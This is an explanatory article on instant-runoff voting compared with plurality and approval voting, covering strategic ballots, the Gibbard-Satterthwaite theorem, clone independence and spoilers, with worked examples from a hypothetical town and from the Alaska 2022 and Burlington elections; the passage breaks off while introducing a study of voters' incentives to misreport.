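# Instant-runoff voting among competing proposals: strategic voting, vote-splitting and monotonicity

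## How do the three voting rules work, and what counts as a strategic vote?

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) chooses one winner from several options. Each voter ranks the options. The count removes the option with the fewest first choices, moves each of its ballots to that voter's next remaining choice, and repeats this until one option remains. Americans mostly call the method ranked-choice voting, Australians call it preferential voting, and the British call it the alternative vote. Australia uses it to elect its House of Representatives, and India uses it to elect its president. The MIT Election Lab, in an explainer updated in June 2026, also lists Alaska, Maine and 36 American cities as users. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) describes it as essentially the only ranking rule, of the many that theorists have studied, to be used in elections for political office.

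Supporters of instant-runoff voting claim that voters can rank the options honestly without fear of wasting their vote, and that similar options do not ruin each other's chances by splitting the same supporters. These two claims account for much of its appeal. Both are made in comparison with other rules, usually plurality voting, in which people vote for one option, and approval voting, in which they may vote for several. The options can be candidates for an office, but they can also be proposals, such as budgets or building plans, one of which will bind everybody.

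### The three rules and one town

Under plurality each voter names one option, and the option that most voters name wins. Under approval voting each voter approves as many options as she likes, every approval counts as one point, and the option with the most points wins. The IRV count takes more steps:

1. Assign each ballot to the option that it ranks highest among those still in the count.
2. If one option holds more than half of the assigned ballots, declare it the winner and stop.
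3. Otherwise remove the option that holds the fewest ballots.
4. Return to step 1, setting aside as exhausted any ballot on which no ranked option remains.

Step 2 only saves time. *Properties of Preferential Election Rules* (Woodall, 1994) describes the same rule without it: the count keeps excluding the option with the fewest votes until one is left. An option with more than half of the ballots can never have the fewest in a later round, so the winner is the same either way. Ties need a further rule, such as drawing lots.

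A town of 100 voters has one vacant site and three plans for it: a library (L), a sports hall (S), and a mixed centre (M) that would house a little of both. The full list of the voters' rankings, called the profile, is as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | L | M | S |
| 33 | S | M | L |
| 14 | M | L | S |
| 14 | M | S | L |

Plurality counts only first choices. L has 39, S has 33 and M has 28, so the town builds the library. Under IRV, no option starts with more than half, so M is eliminated because it has the fewest first choices. Half of its 28 ballots go to L and half to S, and L wins again, 53 to 47. Under approval voting, the result depends on how many options people approve. L wins with 39 approvals if everyone approves only their first choice, but M wins with 100 if everyone approves their top two.

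Yet most of the town would rather have had the mixed centre. In a two-way vote M beats L by 61 to 39, since S's supporters and M's own all prefer it, and it beats S by 67 to 33. An option that would beat every other in this way is a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied such comparisons in the eighteenth century. A profile need not have one, because majorities can run in a circle. This profile does, and both plurality and IRV pass it over. (The early loss of a widely acceptable option for want of first choices goes by the name of centre squeeze.)

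### Compromise, burying and push-over

A strategic vote is a ballot that departs from the voter's true preferences in order to get a better result. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use "manipulation" purely as a technical term for this, and they concede that it may look harmless. If everyone abandons a hopeless third option under plurality, the outcome may be no worse than that of a runoff. They still see several reasons for concern. An option may look hopeless only because nobody knows how many others like it, and then lose even though honest ballots would have elected it. Because the ballots conceal its support, the result does not correct voters' mistaken belief that it was hopeless. Well-informed voters also gain influence over ill-informed ones, and everyone spends effort guessing how others will vote.

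The most familiar kind is the compromise vote, in which a voter ranks a less-liked option first to stop a worse one from winning. In the town, the 33 supporters of the sports hall (S) have the clearest reason to try it, because the library (L) is their worst outcome. They cannot get S, which loses a two-way vote against either rival, but M, their second choice, would beat L if it reached the final round. Suppose three of them rank M first and S second.

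| | L | M | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots, round 1 | 39 | 28 | 33 | M goes out |
| Honest ballots, round 2 | 53 | – | 47 | L wins |
| Three compromise, round 1 | 39 | 31 | 30 | S goes out |
| Three compromise, round 2 | 39 | 61 | – | M wins |

The 30 ballots that still rank S first all rank M second, so M wins by 61 to 39. If only two voters had switched, S would have had 31 ballots to M's 30, M would have been eliminated as before, and L would have won by 53 to 47. The attempt would not have hurt those two voters, though, because L would have beaten S anyway.

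Under plurality, the same change of winner requires twelve S voters to switch to M. Eleven would only bring M level with L at 39, and the twelfth makes it 40 to 39. Fewer voters are needed to stop the library by electing the sports hall. If seven of the voters who rank M, S, L name S instead of M, the sports hall wins by 40 to 39, and these seven prefer it to the library. The same switch would not help them under IRV, because their ballots already count for S in the last round and L wins that round regardless. So on this profile three voters can overturn the IRV result, while overturning the plurality result takes seven. One profile is little evidence of how the rules compare in general, but this one shows that putting one's favourite first is not always safe under IRV.

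IRV changes when a compromise vote helps. Under plurality, a supporter of a weak option has a reason to desert it. Under IRV, she gains nothing by deserting an option that would have been eliminated early, because her ballot moves to her second choice at full value once that option is out. A compromise can help her when her favourite is strong enough to eliminate her second choice but too weak to win afterwards, as S is. *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, a post on the *Journal of Politics* blog, gives a similar case in which two options are equally likely to reach the last round, but only the less-liked one can win there.

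A voter buries a strong rival by ranking it lower than she truly places it, so that it loses to something she likes better. This can work under rules that use the lower rankings from the start, such as the Borda count, which for three options awards two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, supposes that 49% of voters rank a right-of-centre candidate first, a left-of-centre candidate second and a left-wing candidate third. Another 48% put the left-of-centre candidate first and divide evenly over second place, and the last 3% rank the three from left to right. If everyone votes honestly, the left-of-centre candidate wins the Borda count with 148 points per hundred voters to the right-of-centre candidate's 122. If the 49 right-of-centre supporters rank the left-of-centre candidate last, that candidate's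 total drops to 99 and their favourite wins.

Burying can also backfire. Under a Borda count, the library town would choose M, with 128 points. If all 39 supporters of L buried M below S, the sports hall (S), their real last choice, would win with 119 points.

Finally, a push-over vote ranks a weak rival high so that it survives to face the voter's favourite in the last round. In the earlier example, three S supporters were about to give M the victory under IRV by compromising. Suppose L's supporters learn of this plan and two of them put S first. The opening count is then L 37, S 32 and M 31, so M is eliminated and L beats S by 51 to 49. The result depends on how many L supporters do this. With one, M and S tie for last place. With three, L and S tie in the final round, and with four, S wins.

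### Why burying does not pay under IRV

L's supporters had to move S to the top of their ballots. Moving M to the bottom would not have changed the result. If all 39 had written L, S, M instead of L, M, S, the first round would still have been L 39, M 31 and S 30. S would still have been eliminated, and M would still have beaten L by 61 to 39.

This holds for every profile. In *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, Lieberman and Jones (2026) prove it for the single transferable vote, the multi-seat system that becomes IRV when there is one seat to fill. A ballot passes to the options ranked below some option *c* only after *c* has been elected or eliminated, so the voter's rankings below *c* cannot affect whether *c* is elected.

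*Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules* (Woodall, 1996) defines later-no-harm as the requirement that adding a later preference to a ballot should not harm any option already listed, and later-no-help as the requirement that it should not help any. Voters have a reason to rank fewer options if a rule fails later-no-harm. If it fails later-no-help, they have a reason to fill the lower places with options they do not want, which is a form of burying. Lieberman and Jones split each property in two, according to whether the voter adds new options at the end or reorders those already on the ballot. IRV satisfies all four versions.

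With three options, therefore, a voter who ranks her true favourite first has no reason to misreport the other two. Their order matters only if her favourite is eliminated, and she should then support whichever of the remaining two she prefers. With four or more options, she may still gain by misordering the lower places, but only through a compromise or push-over vote further down the ballot, made on the assumption that her favourite will lose. Plurality satisfies both properties trivially, since it ignores everything after the first choice. An approval ballot has no such protection, because a second approval counts immediately and in full against the first.

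Every rule that Lieberman and Jones examine, including the single transferable vote, fails a test they call favourite betrayal. Under each rule, a voter can sometimes gain by casting a compromise vote, in which she swaps her first-place favourite with an option she likes less.

The protection also has a drawback, which hurts M in the library town. All 33 supporters of S prefer the mixed centre to the library, but S stays in until the last round, so the count never reaches their second choices. Woodall gives a very similar example, in which 30% of voters rank *a, b, c*, 25% rank *b, a, c*, 15% rank *c, a, b* and 30% rank *c, b, a*. Head to head, *b* beats each of the others by 55 to 45, but it is eliminated first. He attributes this to a difference in philosophy, with IRV keeping votes near the tops of the ballots and a rule that respects Condorcet winners giving the lower preferences equal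 weight from the outset. Supporters of IRV tend to value the protection of higher choices very highly, but Woodall reports that the philosopher Michael Dummett thought it "quite unreasonable".

Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, proves that a rule which always elects the Condorcet winner must violate both later-no-harm and later-no-help if voters may leave options unranked. To see why it violates later-no-harm, suppose that out of every 15 voters, three list only *a*, three only *b* and three only *c*, while two rank *a, c, b*, two *b, a, c* and two *c, b, a*. The three options are in the same position, so a rule that treats them alike must declare a tie. After a very slight change in the proportions, one option wins, say *a*. If the voters who listed only *a* then add *b* second and *c* third, *b* gains a majority over *c* of about 8 to 7, and *b*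 already led *a* by about 7 to 5. The rule must now elect *b*, the Condorcet winner, so *a* loses because its supporters ranked more options, which violates later-no-harm.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

It would be natural to look for a rule that does better than any of these and never rewards a strategic vote. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that the search is hopeless under fairly mild conditions. In the formulation of Conitzer and Walsh, the theorem concerns rules that return exactly one winner for every profile, with three or more options and no restriction on how voters may rank them. Any such rule has at least one of these properties:

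- It is dictatorial: there is one fixed voter whose favourite wins at every profile.
- It is imposing: some option does not win at any profile.
- It is manipulable: at some profile, some voter can get a winner she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

The last property has an exact form, which Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, write out. Let *f* be the rule and ≻ the honest profile. Voter *i* has a profitable manipulation if there is a ranking ≻′ᵢ such that

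f(≻′ᵢ, ≻₋ᵢ) ≻ᵢ f(≻),

where ≻₋ᵢ stands for everybody else's unchanged ballots. Her true ranking ≻ᵢ decides which winner is better.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves that a rule that lets every option win under some set of votes is free of manipulation if and only if it is a dictatorship. The proof uses coalitions that have the power to block one option in favour of another. If every option can win and the rule cannot be manipulated, the relationships between these coalitions imply that one of them consists of a single voter, who is the dictator.

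Plurality and IRV are neither dictatorial nor imposing, so both are manipulable. Conitzer and Walsh show this for plurality with only three voters. One votes for *a*, one votes for *b*, and the third truly ranks *c, b, a*, with ties going to the earlier letter. If the third voter honestly votes for *c*, the winner is *a*, her last choice, but if she votes for *b*, then *b* wins. A small change to the library town example shows the same for IRV. Suppose two of the voters who ranked S, M, L honestly prefer M, S, L instead, so that S starts with 31 first choices and M with 30. Honest ballots still elect L, but now a single supporter of S can make M win by ranking M first.

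This version of the theorem does not apply directly to approval ballots, because they are not rankings and more than one of them can honestly express the same preferences. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a broader result, which covers any procedure without chance in which people's chosen actions together determine an outcome. Only a trivial procedure can guarantee every participant, whatever her preferences, an action that is best no matter what the others do. Approval voters, too, must therefore sometimes take other people's votes into account.

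Relaxing a condition of the theorem can make honest voting safe. The first condition is the number of options: with only two, nobody gains by misreporting in a majority vote. The second is that voters may hold any ranking. Conitzer and Walsh discuss single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite on either side. If the voters are then lined up by their favourites and the middle voter's favourite is chosen, nobody gains by misreporting. The library town meets this condition, with M between L and S. The fiftieth and fifty-first voters in the line both favour M, so the median rule selects the mixed centre. But nobody can make preferences single-peaked when they are not, and discarding the ballots that do not fit would force those voters to misreport. Single-peaked preferences also do not prevent strategic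 voting under IRV, which the three S supporters manipulated in this town.

Choosing at random can also remove the incentive to vote strategically. If the town drew one ballot at random and built whatever it ranked first, every voter would do best by voting honestly. The library would have a 39% chance, the sports hall 33% and the mixed centre 28%. Gibbard later proved that every strategy-proof random rule is a mixture of rules under which at most one ballot matters and rules under which at most two options can win. Few electorates would accept either kind for an important decision.

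Another hope is that voters will fail to find a successful strategic vote even where one exists. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that finding one under IRV is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in all cases as the number of options grows. Under plurality it is easy. But NP-hardness describes only the worst case. With three options there are only six complete rankings to try, and Berker and colleagues point out that simple heuristics may work well in practice when there are more options.

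The theorem also leaves open how common manipulable profiles are. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that, with three options, a random change of ballot by a random voter has a non-negligible chance of producing a result that voter prefers, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or close to having only two possible winners. Reasonable rules could still differ considerably in how often they can be manipulated.

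Since none of the three rules is immune to strategic voting, it is more useful to ask how often a voter can gain by misreporting her preferences, how much she can gain and how easily she can find the right ballot. Berker and colleagues divide the research since Gibbard and Satterthwaite along similar lines. A rule may do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Their own measure of the gain is the number of extra copies of her honest ballot a voter would need, in the worst case, to do at least as well as she could by misreporting. That number is about half the number of voters under plurality and about the full number under IRV, so IRV does worse on this measure.

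## Does instant-runoff voting stop similar options from splitting the vote?

Supporters of IRV also claim that similar options do not ruin each other's chances. The counting method guarantees this if every voter ranks the similar options next to each other. The claim can fail when the options merely appeal to many of the same people, though it fails less often than under plurality. When it does fail, the option that loses out is usually a compromise that most voters would have preferred to the winner.

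### Clones

Suppose the town's library plan comes in two versions, L₁ and L₂, which differ only in where the entrance goes. Everyone who ranked L now ranks the two versions next to each other in its place. Of the 39 voters who put the library first, 20 prefer L₁ and 19 prefer L₂.

| | L₁ | L₂ | M | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 20 | 19 | 28 | 33 | L₂ goes out |
| Round 2 | 39 | – | 28 | 33 | M goes out |
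| Round 3 | 53 | – | – | 47 | L₁ wins |

Plurality uses only the first row, so the sports hall wins, although 53 of the 100 voters prefer both libraries to it. Under IRV the library still wins. Under approval voting, if the 39 approve both versions, neither loses votes to the other, but if they approve only their favourite, the library vote splits exactly as it does under plurality.

The economist Nicolaus Tideman turned this idea into a general test in 1987. Options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A voting rule passes the test, called independence of clones, if deleting one clone never changes whether a clone wins, or which other option wins if no clone does. Plurality fails the test and IRV passes it, as *Split Cycle* (2020) notes.

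The proof for IRV, ignoring ties, applies to any stage of the count at which at least one clone remains. A ballot counts for an outside option *x* exactly when it ranks *x* above all the clones and every other remaining outside option, because no ballot ranks an outside option between two clones. The total for *x* therefore does not depend on how many clones remain. Let *T* be the clones' combined number of ballots, and let *x* be the remaining outside option with the fewest ballots, *t*.

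- If *T* < *t*, each clone holds fewer than *t* ballots, so the count removes the clones one after another until none remains.
- If *T* > *t*, the count may remove some clones before *x*, but it cannot remove the last one, because a clone on its own holds all *T* ballots. The next outside option to go is *x*.

Neither case depends on the number of clones. The outside options are eliminated in the same order, and the block either is eliminated at the same point in that order or wins. Filing a plan twice therefore neither helps nor hurts its chances.

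The proof assumes that voters rank all the clones. Suppose seven of the 19 supporters of L₂ list only L₂. Their ballots are exhausted after the first round, so L₁ reaches the last round with 46 ballots instead of 53 and loses to the sports hall, which has 47. Ballots that name only one candidate are common in practice. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts their median share at about 35% in American three-candidate ranked elections without a dominant candidate.

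### Similar options that are not clones

Exact clones rarely occur in a large electorate, because someone will rank another option between them. In the original library town, 86 of the 100 voters rank the mixed centre (M) and the sports hall (S) next to each other. The other 14 rank the library (L) between them, in the order M, L, S, so the guarantee no longer applies. L wins with S on the ballot, but if S withdrew, M would face L alone and win by 61 to 39. S is therefore a spoiler, a losing option whose presence changes which other option wins.

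The protection weakens gradually, however. If four of those 14 voters ranked S above L, S would win the last round by 51 to 49, and the winner would again come from the pair.

*Split Cycle* gives a similar example, in which a third candidate enters a two-way race and makes the Condorcet winner lose under IRV. Independence of clones does not cover such cases. McCune and Wilson (2024) report in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* that people often claim the single transferable vote, the family to which IRV belongs, is immune or nearly immune to spoilers. Only the claim of near immunity is defensible for IRV.

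IRV deals with the best-known kind of spoiler. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, recall the common view that Ralph Nader, a minor candidate, cost Al Gore the presidency in 2000. With three options, only the losing finalist can be a spoiler under IRV. The option eliminated first cannot change the winner, because the last round is the same two-way contest that voters would have had without it.

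IRV is also never more prone to spoilers than plurality, if a spoiler can be a set of losing options whose removal changes the winner. Suppose that plurality elects *w* and that no such set exists. Then *w* has the most first choices in every subset of the options that contains it. IRV never removes the option with the most first choices, so it also elects *w* from each of these subsets, and removing losers cannot change the IRV winner. Every profile with a spoiler under IRV therefore has one under plurality.

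Instant-runoff voting (IRV) can stop similar candidates from splitting the vote, as it did in the 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington. The last three candidates were Bunney with 118,690 ballots, McCarthy with 92,208 and Goings with 77,417. Bunney would have won a plurality vote among these three, with Goings as the spoiler. IRV transferred Goings's ballots to those voters' next choices, and McCarthy beat Bunney by 136,346 to 132,292.

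### Centre squeeze and the Alaska election of August 2022

McCune and Wilson (2026) point out in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* that, with three options, IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner exactly when that option has the fewest first choices, because otherwise it would reach the last round and win there. In a typical centre squeeze, the Condorcet winner has a rival on each side.

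A simple model shows when this happens. Put the options on a line at positions *a* < *m* < *b*, and let every voter rank them by distance. The voters who rank the middle option first are those between the two halfway points, (*a* + *m*)/2 and (*m* + *b*)/2. If *F* gives the share of voters to the left of a point, the three first-choice shares are

- left option: F((a + m)/2)
- middle option: F((m + b)/2) − F((a + m)/2)
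- right option: 1 − F((m + b)/2)

and the middle option goes out first when its share is the smallest. Suppose the voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the middle option stands at 50. With rivals at 30 and 70, it has the voters from 40 to 60, or 20%, against 40% for each rival, and it goes out. With rivals at 10 and 90, it has 40% against 30% each, so it survives and wins. A squeeze therefore needs rivals close to the centre or an electorate with few people in the middle.

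Plurality has the same problem. *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* cites a 2004 result by Grofman and Feld that IRV is at least as likely as plurality to elect the median candidate when preferences are single-peaked and there are at most four candidates.

A squeeze occurred in Alaska on 16 August 2022, in a special election to fill the state's US House seat after its longtime holder, Don Young, died. About 190,000 people voted in the election, which *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) describes as the state's first under ranked-choice voting. Alaskans had approved the system in a 2020 referendum. The candidates were a Democrat, Mary Peltola, and two Republicans, former governor Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. A fourth, the independent Al Gross, had withdrawn. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska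 Special Election for US House*, reconstructed the count from the ballot records, leaving out write-in candidates.

| | Peltola | Palin | Begich | Exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 75,799 (40.2%) | 58,973 (31.3%) | 53,810 (28.5%) | – |
| Transfers from Begich | 15,467 | 27,053 | – | 11,290 |
| Last round | 91,266 | 86,026 | – | 11,290 |

Peltola won with 51.5% of the ballots that remained. The records also show the result of each two-way contest.

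| Contest | Votes |
|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 |
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 |

Begich was the Condorcet winner but was eliminated first. Palin would have lost head-to-head to either Begich or Peltola, but she was a spoiler because Begich would have beaten Peltola if Palin had not run. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023), a separate analysis of the ballot records, also identifies Begich as the Condorcet winner.

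The two Republicans together had 59.8% of the first choices. If every voter had treated them as clones, one of them would have won. But IRV could not unite the Republican vote because only half of Begich's supporters ranked Palin second, while 29% ranked Peltola second and 21% ranked nobody else. Peltola's final margin was 5,240 votes, so Palin would have won if half of the voters who listed only Begich had ranked her second. Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that a majority of Alaskans apparently wanted a Republican and a majority did not want Palin.

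Plurality would have done no better on these ballots, since Peltola also led on first choices and Palin would have been a spoiler there too. The difference is that IRV is supposed to make such calculations unnecessary. For the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin, Begich, Peltola, honest voting produced their last choice. If 2,582 of them had ranked Begich first, Palin would have gone out instead and Begich would have won. This is the compromise vote that S's supporters could use in the library town. (The same ballots also contain a monotonicity failure, in which extra support would have made Peltola lose.)

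The three candidates ran again in November, with a fourth who received less than 2% of the vote. Peltola had gained support and was now the Condorcet winner, and the race no longer had a spoiler. Palin still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich.

### How often does IRV miss the Condorcet winner?

Such cases are rare in the American records. Graham-Squire and McCune collected the ballots of 182 elections between 2004 and 2022 in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. They left out elections with a majority candidate because that candidate wins at once and is always the Condorcet winner. They found a spoiler in three elections, or 1.6%. This count is a minimum, because elections with many candidates, such as one in Minneapolis with 35, have too many sets of losers to check. Of the 181 elections with a Condorcet winner, IRV failed to elect that candidate in two, or 1.1%. They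 also cite an earlier study by McCune and Wilson, which found two spoilers in 170 elections, most of which are in the same database.

Besides the Alaska election, the other election that missed a Condorcet winner was the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont. When three candidates remained, Wright had 3,297 ballots, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. Montroll was eliminated and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064, although Montroll would have won head-to-head against Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and against Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. The city later repealed IRV.

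FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, calls it misleading in *Defining the spoiler effect* to say that Wright spoiled this election. Wright was not a minor candidate, since he led among the last three. But his withdrawal would still have changed the winner from Kiss to Montroll, so Montroll's supporters have the same complaint whether or not Wright is called a spoiler. Plurality voting among these three would have elected Wright, who loses to each of the others head-to-head.

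The third spoiler appeared in a 2021 Minneapolis city council election. Arab would have beaten Gordon, Gordon would have beaten Worlobah, and Worlobah beat Arab in the last round by 4,056 to 4,037. No rule that follows the majority in two-way contests could have avoided a spoiler here, because whoever won, one of the losers would have won if the other had withdrawn.

These rates are a poor forecast for a close contest among three strong options. In their article on Alaska, Graham-Squire and McCune note that such anomalies are much more likely when the result is close. In many real elections, no third candidate comes near to winning, so IRV has little opportunity to fail. It has a good opportunity to fail in the library town, where the first choices are 39, 33 and 28.

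The best comparison with plurality comes from a larger project, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covers about 4,000 real elections with ranked ballots, including some 2,000 political ones from the United States, Australia and Scotland. The methods least prone to spoilers were IRV and Condorcet methods, which always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. IRV and Condorcet methods also nearly always chose the same winner. Volić (2025), writing for the team in *New study finds a more effective way to hold US elections*, reports that plurality produced a spoiler up to 15 times as often as IRV.

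That figure is the top of a range, and it comes from applying plurality rules to ballots that people filled in for a ranked count. It probably overstates how often spoilers would decide real plurality elections, but only because some voters would already have abandoned weak favourites, and some candidates would have decided not to run, to avoid splitting the vote.

### Does the loss of a compromise make the result much worse?

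Missing the Condorcet winner would matter less if the winner were nearly as acceptable. McCune and Wilson (2026) look at the worst possibility, that IRV elects the least popular of three candidates. On two definitions this is impossible. The candidate with the fewest first choices goes out at once, and a candidate who loses every two-way contest would lose the last round. They therefore test four other measures:

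- the lowest Borda score
- the lowest score under Bucklin voting, which adds second places to first places if nobody has a majority of first choices
- the most last places
- the greatest total distance from the voters, in models that place voters and candidates in a space of opinions

If all profiles of complete rankings are equally likely, the IRV winner has the lowest Borda score in 1.8% of large elections, the lowest Bucklin score in 5.0% and the most last-place rankings in 6.4%. Most simulations that place voters and candidates in a space of opinions give rates between 0% and 5%. The highest rate among the listed sample results is 21.2%, for how often the IRV winner is the candidate farthest from the voters. It occurs in an electorate polarised on two issues at once, where about a third of voters rank only one candidate.

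They also reduced 401 American elections to the last three candidates. In only two did the winner come last on the Borda or Bucklin score, even though they tried three ways of giving Borda points to partial ballots. One was the Minneapolis election with its circular majorities, and the other was a centre squeeze in Moab, Utah. Centre squeeze was also the usual cause in the simulations. Plurality was much more likely than IRV to elect the candidate furthest from the voters. In some polarised electorates, however, plurality compared well with IRV at avoiding the candidate with the lowest Borda score.

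When three candidates lie on a line and every voter ranks all of them, IRV never elects the candidate with the most last places. Nobody ranks the middle candidate last, so whichever outer candidate has more last places has a majority of them. That candidate would lose a two-way contest against either of the others, so it cannot win IRV's final round. In the library town, 53 voters rank the sports hall last and 47 the library. IRV fails to choose the Condorcet winner there, but it does avoid the sports hall, the plan most voters rank last.

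Other research measures how far winners are from the middle of the electorate. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, challenge the hope that IRV will reduce political polarisation. They used the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, to place simulated voters in each state on a line. They drew four voters at random as candidates, and each voter ranked all four by distance. The Condorcet winners were much closer to the median voter than the IRV winners were.

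McCune and colleagues rebuilt this model with a different survey question and then relaxed its assumptions. They simulated 100,000 elections per state under each version. The table shows the winner's average distance from the median voter, on a line one unit long, with four candidates and a two-peaked electorate.

| Voters' behaviour | IRV | Condorcet method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes and ranks all four | 0.142 | 0.101 | 40.6% |
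| Voters leave distant candidates unranked | 0.148 | 0.144 | 2.8% |
| The same, with abstention and errors about candidates' positions | 0.183 | 0.173 | 5.8% |

The gap closes almost entirely because the Condorcet method gets worse. When voters leave distant candidates unranked, its average distance rises by more than 40%, while IRV's barely changes. A Condorcet method uses lower rankings to find a central candidate, and partial ballots leave those rankings out.

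This weakens the case for replacing IRV with a Condorcet method, but it does not show that centre squeeze is harmless. The result depends on why people stop ranking. When the model cut ballots short at random, the gap closed less in the Michigan simulations, and McCune and colleagues do not know which assumption is more realistic. In one set of Michigan simulations, the winners under IRV and the Condorcet method were about equally moderate on average, but the two methods chose different winners in roughly 35% of elections.

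Voters might rank more candidates if a Condorcet method made those rankings count. McCune and colleagues doubt it, since many voters leave candidates unranked under IRV even though they have no real reason to. A Condorcet method would give some of them a reason, because it violates later-no-harm, meaning that ranking a second choice can hurt a voter's first choice. Palin asked her supporters in Alaska to rank only her, and 36% did. If about 8,500 more had done so, Peltola would have replaced Begich as the Condorcet winner on the ballots.

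### Should a winner need committed supporters?

Some defenders of IRV deny that Begich or the mixed centre ought to have won. A voter may rank an option second because she likes it almost as much as her favourite, or only because she dislikes it less than the third, and a two-way count treats both alike. Suppose 49 voters rank L, M, S, another 49 rank S, M, L, and two put M first. M beats each rival by 51 to 49, yet almost nobody actively wants it. McCune and colleagues add that the public may not accept a winner with the fewest first choices, and in a three-candidate race any Condorcet winner who loses under IRV has the fewest.

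Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, defend the opposite view. They hold that the majority's choice should win, that a compromise is better than either of two opposing extremes, and that opinions about a third candidate should not decide between two serious ones. These principles are hard to accept in the example where M has two first choices, because the other 98 voters rank another option first. They are easier to accept in the library town, where M has 28 first choices, only five fewer than S.

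IRV does not reliably secure committed support. In 95 of the 182 American elections, the winner finished with no more than half of all ballots cast because so many ballots were exhausted. A proposal can also win with few first choices. When there were two versions of the library, L₁ won after starting with 20 first choices, while the mixed centre started with 28 and was eliminated. L₁ survived because the second choices of L₂'s supporters were counted in time to save it, whereas those of the sports hall's supporters were not counted in time to save the mixed centre.

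## How much can a single voter gain by misreporting, and do voters try?

When a count eliminates a compromise proposal early, some voters would have done better to rank it first, but they learn this only afterwards. Before the count, a voter has only a rough idea of how others will vote, and her one ballot will almost certainly not change the result. Whether she has a reason to misreport depends on what her ballot would do in the few unlikely cases where it matters.

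### The expected gain from a strategic ballot

Suppose a voter gives each option *x* a utility u(x), a number for how much she would like it to win. Her honest ballot is *h*, and she is thinking of casting *b* instead. If π(x → y) is the probability that the switch changes the winner from *x* to *y*, her expected gain is

G(b) = Σ π(x → y) · [u(y) − u(x)],

summed over all pairs of options. Each term is the chance of being decisive in one particular way, times what that change is worth to her. She has a reason to misreport if some ballot *b* makes G positive.

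Under plurality with three options, one vote matters only when two options are level, or nearly level, for first place. Three pairs can be level, so there are three such events. In the library town, 39 voters put the library (L) first, 33 the sports hall (S) and 28 the mixed centre (M). Take a voter whose true ranking is M, S, L and who is thinking of naming S. If p(SL) is the chance that one extra vote would decide between S and L, and likewise for the other pairs, her gain is

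G = p(SL) · [u(S) − u(L)] − p(ML) · [u(M) − u(L)] − 2 · p(MS) · [u(M) − u(S)].

The positive term is the help she gives S against L. The negative terms are what she loses by abandoning M, and the last one counts double because her switch changes the gap between M and S by two votes. Since M is in third place, S and L are by far the most likely pair to tie for first, so naming S will benefit her unless she only slightly prefers it to L.

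Under IRV, a tie for last place can also decide the winner. Suppose S and M tie for last place and L is safe from elimination. If both S and M would beat L in the final round, the tie determines whether S or M wins. If only M would beat L, it determines whether M or L wins, and if only S would, whether S or L wins. Each of the three pairs that can tie for last place therefore gives three ways to change the winner. Adding the three possible ties in the final round makes twelve kinds of decisive event, compared with three under plurality.

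Most of them count against a compromise vote. The table shows what can happen when a voter whose true ranking is S, M, L ranks M first.

| Near-tie | Changes that help her | Changes that hurt her |
|---|---|---|
| S and M for last place | L → M, if M would beat L but S would not | S → M, if both would beat L; S → L, if only S would |
| M and L for last place | L → M or L → S, if L would beat S | S → M, if S would beat L but lose to M |
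| S and L for last place | none | S → M or S → L, if S would beat M; M → L, if M would beat S but lose to L |
| S and M in the last round | none | S → M |

The most likely of these in the library town is a tie between S and M for last place. Suppose the voter values S at 10, M at 7 and L at 0, and is sure that M would beat L. In such a tie, ranking M first gets her 7, while ranking S first gets her 10 if S then beats L and 0 if it loses. Ignoring the rarer events, the compromise of ranking M first is worthwhile if she thinks L has more than a 30% chance of beating S.

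To make that judgement, she needs to know more than she would under plurality. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that under plurality the current scores are enough to show whether a strategic vote helps, though polls report those scores with some error. Under IRV, the first-choice totals are not enough. If all 28 of M's supporters ranked S second, the first-choice totals would still be 39, 33 and 28, but S would beat L by 61 to 39, so S's supporters should rank it first.

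### How large is the incentive in real electorates?

The blog post on IRV and strategic voting cited earlier summarises a study by Eggers and Nowacki (2024), *Susceptibility to Strategic Voting*, which applies this calculation to real preferences. They used 160 election surveys with about 220,000 voters in total. For each voter, they compared the expected utility of the honest ballot with that of the best possible ballot, once under plurality and once under IRV. The difference is zero for voters whose best ballot is the honest one. They measure a rule's susceptibility to strategic voting by averaging this difference across voters and surveys.

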